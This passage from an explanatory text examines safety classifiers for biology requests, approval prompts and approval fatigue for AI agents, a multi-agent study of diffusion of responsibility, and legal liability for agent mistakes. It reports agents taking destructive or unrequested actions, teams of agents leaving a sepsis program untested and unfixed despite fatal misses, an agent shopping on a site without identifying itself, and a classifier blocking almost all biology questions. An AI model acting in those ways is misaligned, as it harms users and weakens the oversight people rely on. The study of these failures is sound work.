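Automated screening produces false alarms, as detectors of AI-written essays do, but the problem is worse because harmful requests are far rarer than AI-written essays. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests about biology, of which 100, or one in 100,000, are harmful. A classifier that detects 99% of harmful requests will catch 99 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will produce 99,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct.

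In general, the share of flags that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When harmful requests are this rare, a better detection rate hardly changes that share, because catching all 100 would add only one correct flag. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

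Reviewing the 100,098 flags at ten minutes each would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A second automated check would reduce the load. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave about 98 real flags and 1,000 false ones, or one real flag in 11. The two checks would probably share some mistakes, since both could wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's questions.

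The response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. Closing an account after a single flag would punish about 1,000 innocent people for each guilty one. For Fable 5, Anthropic used a much milder response and sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, to answer instead. A million users can tolerate an occasional weaker answer more easily than an investigation.

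The false alarm rate also depends on what the classifier is meant to flag. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifier to flag dual-use research as well as clearly harmful requests, so flagging a virologist's legitimate dual-use work does not count as a false alarm. As a safety margin, Anthropic also had the classifier flag some requests that were very likely harmless. At its launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, including many about ordinary health. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

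Screening is easier where there are fewer requests and more information about each. With the same 1% false alarm rate, a cloud laboratory that receives 2,000 orders a year would have about 20 false alarms, few enough for someone to call each customer. The laboratory would also know who the customer is and exactly what they want to make, whereas a chatbot may have only one ambiguous question.

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how many requests are harmful. They also give every missed request equal weight. If the one request in 100 that gets through is from a confused teenager, it may not matter, but a skilled group would deliberately make its requests look ordinary, so the detection rate for the most dangerous users may be well below the average.

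### Open access or restriction

Open access has made much of modern biology possible. Researchers who can download data and software without applying for access can check each other's results and build on them quickly. Steph Guerra of RAND says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that biological data is freely available because the field is for "discovery and saving lives". Biological knowledge also helps people defend against natural and deliberately spread diseases, and someone designing a vaccine may need information that a restriction would cover.

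Restrictions also burden some users more than others. A large drug company can fill in a verification form and wait for a reply, but a graduate student at a small university or a doctor in a poor country may not have the right documents. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. If a model gives novices only modest help, as Hong's trial suggests, blocking thousands of researchers to stop a few novices would do more harm than good.

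The argument for restriction is that the possible harm is large and permanent. An engineered disease could spread far beyond its intended victims, and nobody can recall a dataset or model once others have copied it. Even a small probability of such harm may therefore justify restrictions with considerable drawbacks. The trial also tested novices, whereas Anthropic is more concerned about well-resourced groups, which already have the laboratory skills the novices lacked. Delay also has some value because it gives vaccine makers and DNA suppliers time to prepare.

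Most proposals in this debate fall between the two positions. Guerra supports large public projects to produce biological data, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, has proposed matching access to the risk of each biological AI tool, according to the technology site Stuff. SecureBio's three tiers follow the same principle.

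Tiered access works best if the top tier is small. Few people need the most dangerous information, so verifying them takes little effort, and a narrow rule is easier for a classifier to apply than a ban on anything that resembles virology. Screening DNA orders also adds relatively little work for ordinary researchers, since they already give the supplier a name, an address and the exact sequence. The case for blocking general biology questions is much weaker, because the answers are mostly in textbooks and nearly everyone who asks has a harmless reason.

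## Permission and responsibility: who approves an action and who answers for it

A DNA supplier knows which customer placed an order. But when an agent books a hotel or answers an email, it is harder to tell who authorised the action, partly because people use "permission" to mean three different things.

When users sign in, they grant a connector access to whatever their account lets it reach. Approval settings then determine when the host must ask before using that access. Neither shows what the user intended. An assistant that cancelled a hospital appointment to free up Friday could have had both write access to the calendar and a setting that let it make changes without asking. Software can check access and settings exactly, but the model has to infer intent from what the user wrote.

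### ChatGPT's four settings

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings. Not every account or app offers all of them.

| Setting | Reading a calendar | A low-risk change | A higher-risk change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks or refuses |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks or refuses |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
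| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Usually goes ahead |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless the user, the workspace or the app has a different setting. Users may find it hard to predict what this setting will allow. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need review include sending a message, editing a record, making a purchase and changing who can see a file, which cover most of what an app can change. The general menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but the option is available for some apps and accounts.

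One button on the approval card approves the current action and lets ChatGPT take future low-risk actions in the same account without asking. A user who clicks it to finish one task therefore also authorizes low-risk actions in later tasks.

Financial trades have stricter rules. Suppose a user wants ChatGPT to sell ten shares. They install the broker's plugin, which does not authorise anything by itself, and then connect their brokerage account, which gives ChatGPT only the data and actions the broker supports. When ChatGPT proposes the sale, the user has to confirm it through a process the broker controls. The broker then carries out the sale and issues a receipt. OpenAI requires a separate confirmation for every trade, whatever permissions the user has saved.

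The broker's control of the confirmation matters because the broker will carry out the order. If the model misread "ten shares" as "ten thousand dollars' worth", its summary might repeat the mistake, while the broker's screen should show the order as the broker received it. But the broker can't know that the user meant to sell shares in a different company.

### When approval is real oversight

An approval is real oversight if the person sees the action, understands what it will do, has time to consider it and can refuse. Each condition can fail on its own. Grigorev saw the command that deleted the course platform and could have refused it, but didn't understand what it would delete. Yue understood that the agent was deleting mail but couldn't stop it from a phone.

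Batch approvals weaken the first condition. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who uses ChatGPT to maintain a list of software tasks in Notion complains about having to confirm every update. They always say yes, so they ask for an option to allow bulk updates for 30 minutes. This seems reasonable for changing the status of 40 tasks, because the updates are alike and easy to reverse. It would be a poor way to approve 40 emails to customers, since one of them might contain a promise that the company can't keep. The same problem arises in laboratories when a single approval starts a campaign of experiments.

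Users can oversee a batch of actions more easily if the host shows the batch's limits and any unusual items. "Change 40 tasks to 'done', including two that belong to other people" is easier to check than a list of 40 nearly identical lines, which users will mostly scroll past.

Unattended tasks are harder to oversee. When an incoming email starts a task and ChatGPT pauses for approval, the user may have hours to decide, but they didn't start the task, may not have read the email, and have to reconstruct the situation from a card on their phone. If the setting lets the action go ahead without approval, nobody sees it beforehand, and the only human decision was to set up the task, perhaps months earlier. That decision can still be good oversight of a narrow task, such as filing receipts in a folder, but it is hardly oversight at all if the task is to "deal with" whatever arrives.

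### How people approve in practice

People who see many approval prompts stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

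In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed. Using both would have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

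The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. The commands were also obviously dangerous. A person has a bigger advantage when a command looks harmless but isn't what they wanted, and the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, which gave it an interest in the outcome.

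Its data from real sessions are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, those who chose auto mode may have had different projects, and a model graded the harm.

The same users who approve 97% of single commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than objections to something dangerous, but they suggest that people consider a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

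Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. They seem to watch and step in instead of approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

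Interrupting an agent works well when a mistake develops slowly, as when the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds. Someone or something has to check a single irreversible step before the agent takes it.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents. About 73% seemed to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, although some of those may have been simulations. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%), where mistakes are hardest to spot, than on the simplest ones (87%). These figures date from before February 2026, and because Claude saw only one call at a time, it could easily have missed reviews that happened later.

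### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Approval gets harder when several agents share a job, because each may assume that another is responsible for a problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

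In one task, the agents had to write a program to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending, and they had been told that a missed case was fatal.

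Teams accepted many more missed cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. More capable models didn't always have bigger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest, at three points, on a second task involving a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation.

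Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' records to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more cases than teams' programs. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about four points. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker for the recommender, but it fits the explanation well.

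Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including group chats, having agents review each other's work, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to give one agent the job of making sure the whole system was safe, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks force a conflict between safety and cost that many jobs don't have.

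### One wrong booking

The people and companies behind an agent can have the same problem. Suppose an employee of a small Dutch company asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference in Frankfurt. The conference is in Frankfurt an der Oder, on the Polish border, but the assistant finds a good rate on a non-refundable room in Frankfurt am Main, nearly 500 kilometres away. It shows a card that reads "Hotel, Frankfurt, four nights, €1,200", and the employee clicks "Allow".

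| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done | What its terms usually disclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How often the model confuses places with the same name | Train it to ask | The accuracy of the output |
| Host | That the card left out the address | Show the address and refund terms | Errors by the model and by outside services |
| Plug-in author | That the tool accepts a city name alone | Require an exact location | Any warranty, if the code is open source |
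| Hotel website | That the rate was non-refundable | Allow an hour to cancel | Mistakes in the customer's details |
| Employer | That staff approve many cards a day | Allow only refundable rates | Purchases outside its travel policy |
| Employee | Where the conference was | Read the hotel's address | Nothing, having only accepted other people's terms |

The employee, the host and the plug-in author could each have prevented the mistake, and each can blame someone else. The employee had the most important piece of information, but the host decided how much of the booking to show on the card. The plug-in author could have fixed the problem for every user by adding one field, though perhaps nobody had told them about it.

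The terms mostly leave the loss with whoever uses the software. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that it can't guarantee the cost or completion of transactions made through financial plugins. Its consumer terms outside Europe have capped its liability at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is greater. The MIT licence, which many open-source plug-ins use, provides the software "as is" and excludes the author's liability. European consumer law restricts such clauses, but it doesn't protect the Dutch company, which isn't a consumer.

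### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns duties along this chain before anything goes wrong. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give companies that build on them the information they need. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or help decide who gets credit. Providers must design each system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it automatically and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Real oversight requires similar conditions, since an employee without the authority to overrule the system can't really refuse. A company that supplies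 a tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. Authors of free open-source tools are exempt from this.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't affect the Frankfurt booking, because an assistant that books hotels isn't normally high-risk.

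The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove and the claim is likely to be true. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability in their terms. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

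The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. If a defective assistant deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim. The Dutch company has no claim, because only individuals can claim and because €1,200 spent on the wrong room is a purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Contracts and ordinary national law will therefore decide most disputes about bad bookings and mistaken emails.

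### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a system that only produced text. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel.

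In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, after its website chatbot misstated a policy. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

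The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not an action, but its reasoning should still apply to a company whose agent promises a customer a refund. It gives less guidance on the Frankfurt booking, where the agent was working for the buyer. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, so a buyer usually can't escape a purchase just by saying an agent made it.

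### Whether a website has to accept agents

The hotel website in the example never agreed to deal with an agent. Amazon has gone to court over this kind of consent. Before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't want the company's AI products in its store. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway, for users signed in to their own accounts, and didn't identify itself as an agent in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

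Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity said that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

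The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled that order in August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the store but never contact Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and the assistant was the user's tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

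The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm the assistant causes, and whether more control over the assistant would change the outcome. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision may give AI developers some protection. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the decision in place in September.

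Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September. Amazon told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. It objected that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, although Meta had said that Muse couldn't see passwords. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

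Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair when an agent creates costs or security problems for a shop, but less convincing when the customer could make the same purchase by hand. Amazon also has its own AI agents to promote. Requiring agents to identify themselves would let websites set different rules for them, but a large shop could then easily block its rivals' agents.

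The August ruling protected Perplexity by treating the assistant's visits as the user's own. If a court applied the same reasoning to a breach of Amazon's terms, the user could be the one in breach.

### Platforms or users

The argument for making platforms pay for mistakes is that they can prevent more of them with less effort than users can. A host that sees thousands of wrong bookings can redesign its approval card once, while each user sees only their own mistake. Suppose one booking in 10,000 is wrong and costs €1,200. That averages 12 cents per booking, which a host could add to its price. If users instead spent 30 seconds checking every booking and caught every mistake, they would need about 83 hours to prevent one loss. If they caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, they would need over 600 hours, saving about €2 for each hour of checking.

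One argument for making users pay is that only they know what they want. The host can't tell which Frankfurt someone means if they never say. Users who always got a refund would also have no reason to read the card, and some would blame the agent after changing their minds. Making plug-in authors fully liable could drive out small ones, who may earn nothing from their work and can't insure it, leaving the largest companies to supply most tools.

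A sensible division would make each party responsible for what it controls. Users would answer for what they asked for and for choices that the host put clearly in front of them. The host would answer for actions outside the request and for cards that left out something important, and it could recover the money from a plug-in author whose commercial tool was at fault. A company that uses an agent to deal with the public would answer to the public for it, as Air Canada did. In the Frankfurt case, the host would probably pay most of the €1,200, because the card didn't show which Frankfurt was meant. If the card had shown the full address, the employer would bear the loss.

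This division depends on records of what the user asked for, what the card displayed and which tool calls followed. The host has most of these. OpenAI lets eligible business and university customers review available logs of app activity, but someone with a personal account may have little more than the conversation and a receipt. Under the new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible. A company suing over a hotel room will have to rely on whatever its contract or national law provides.
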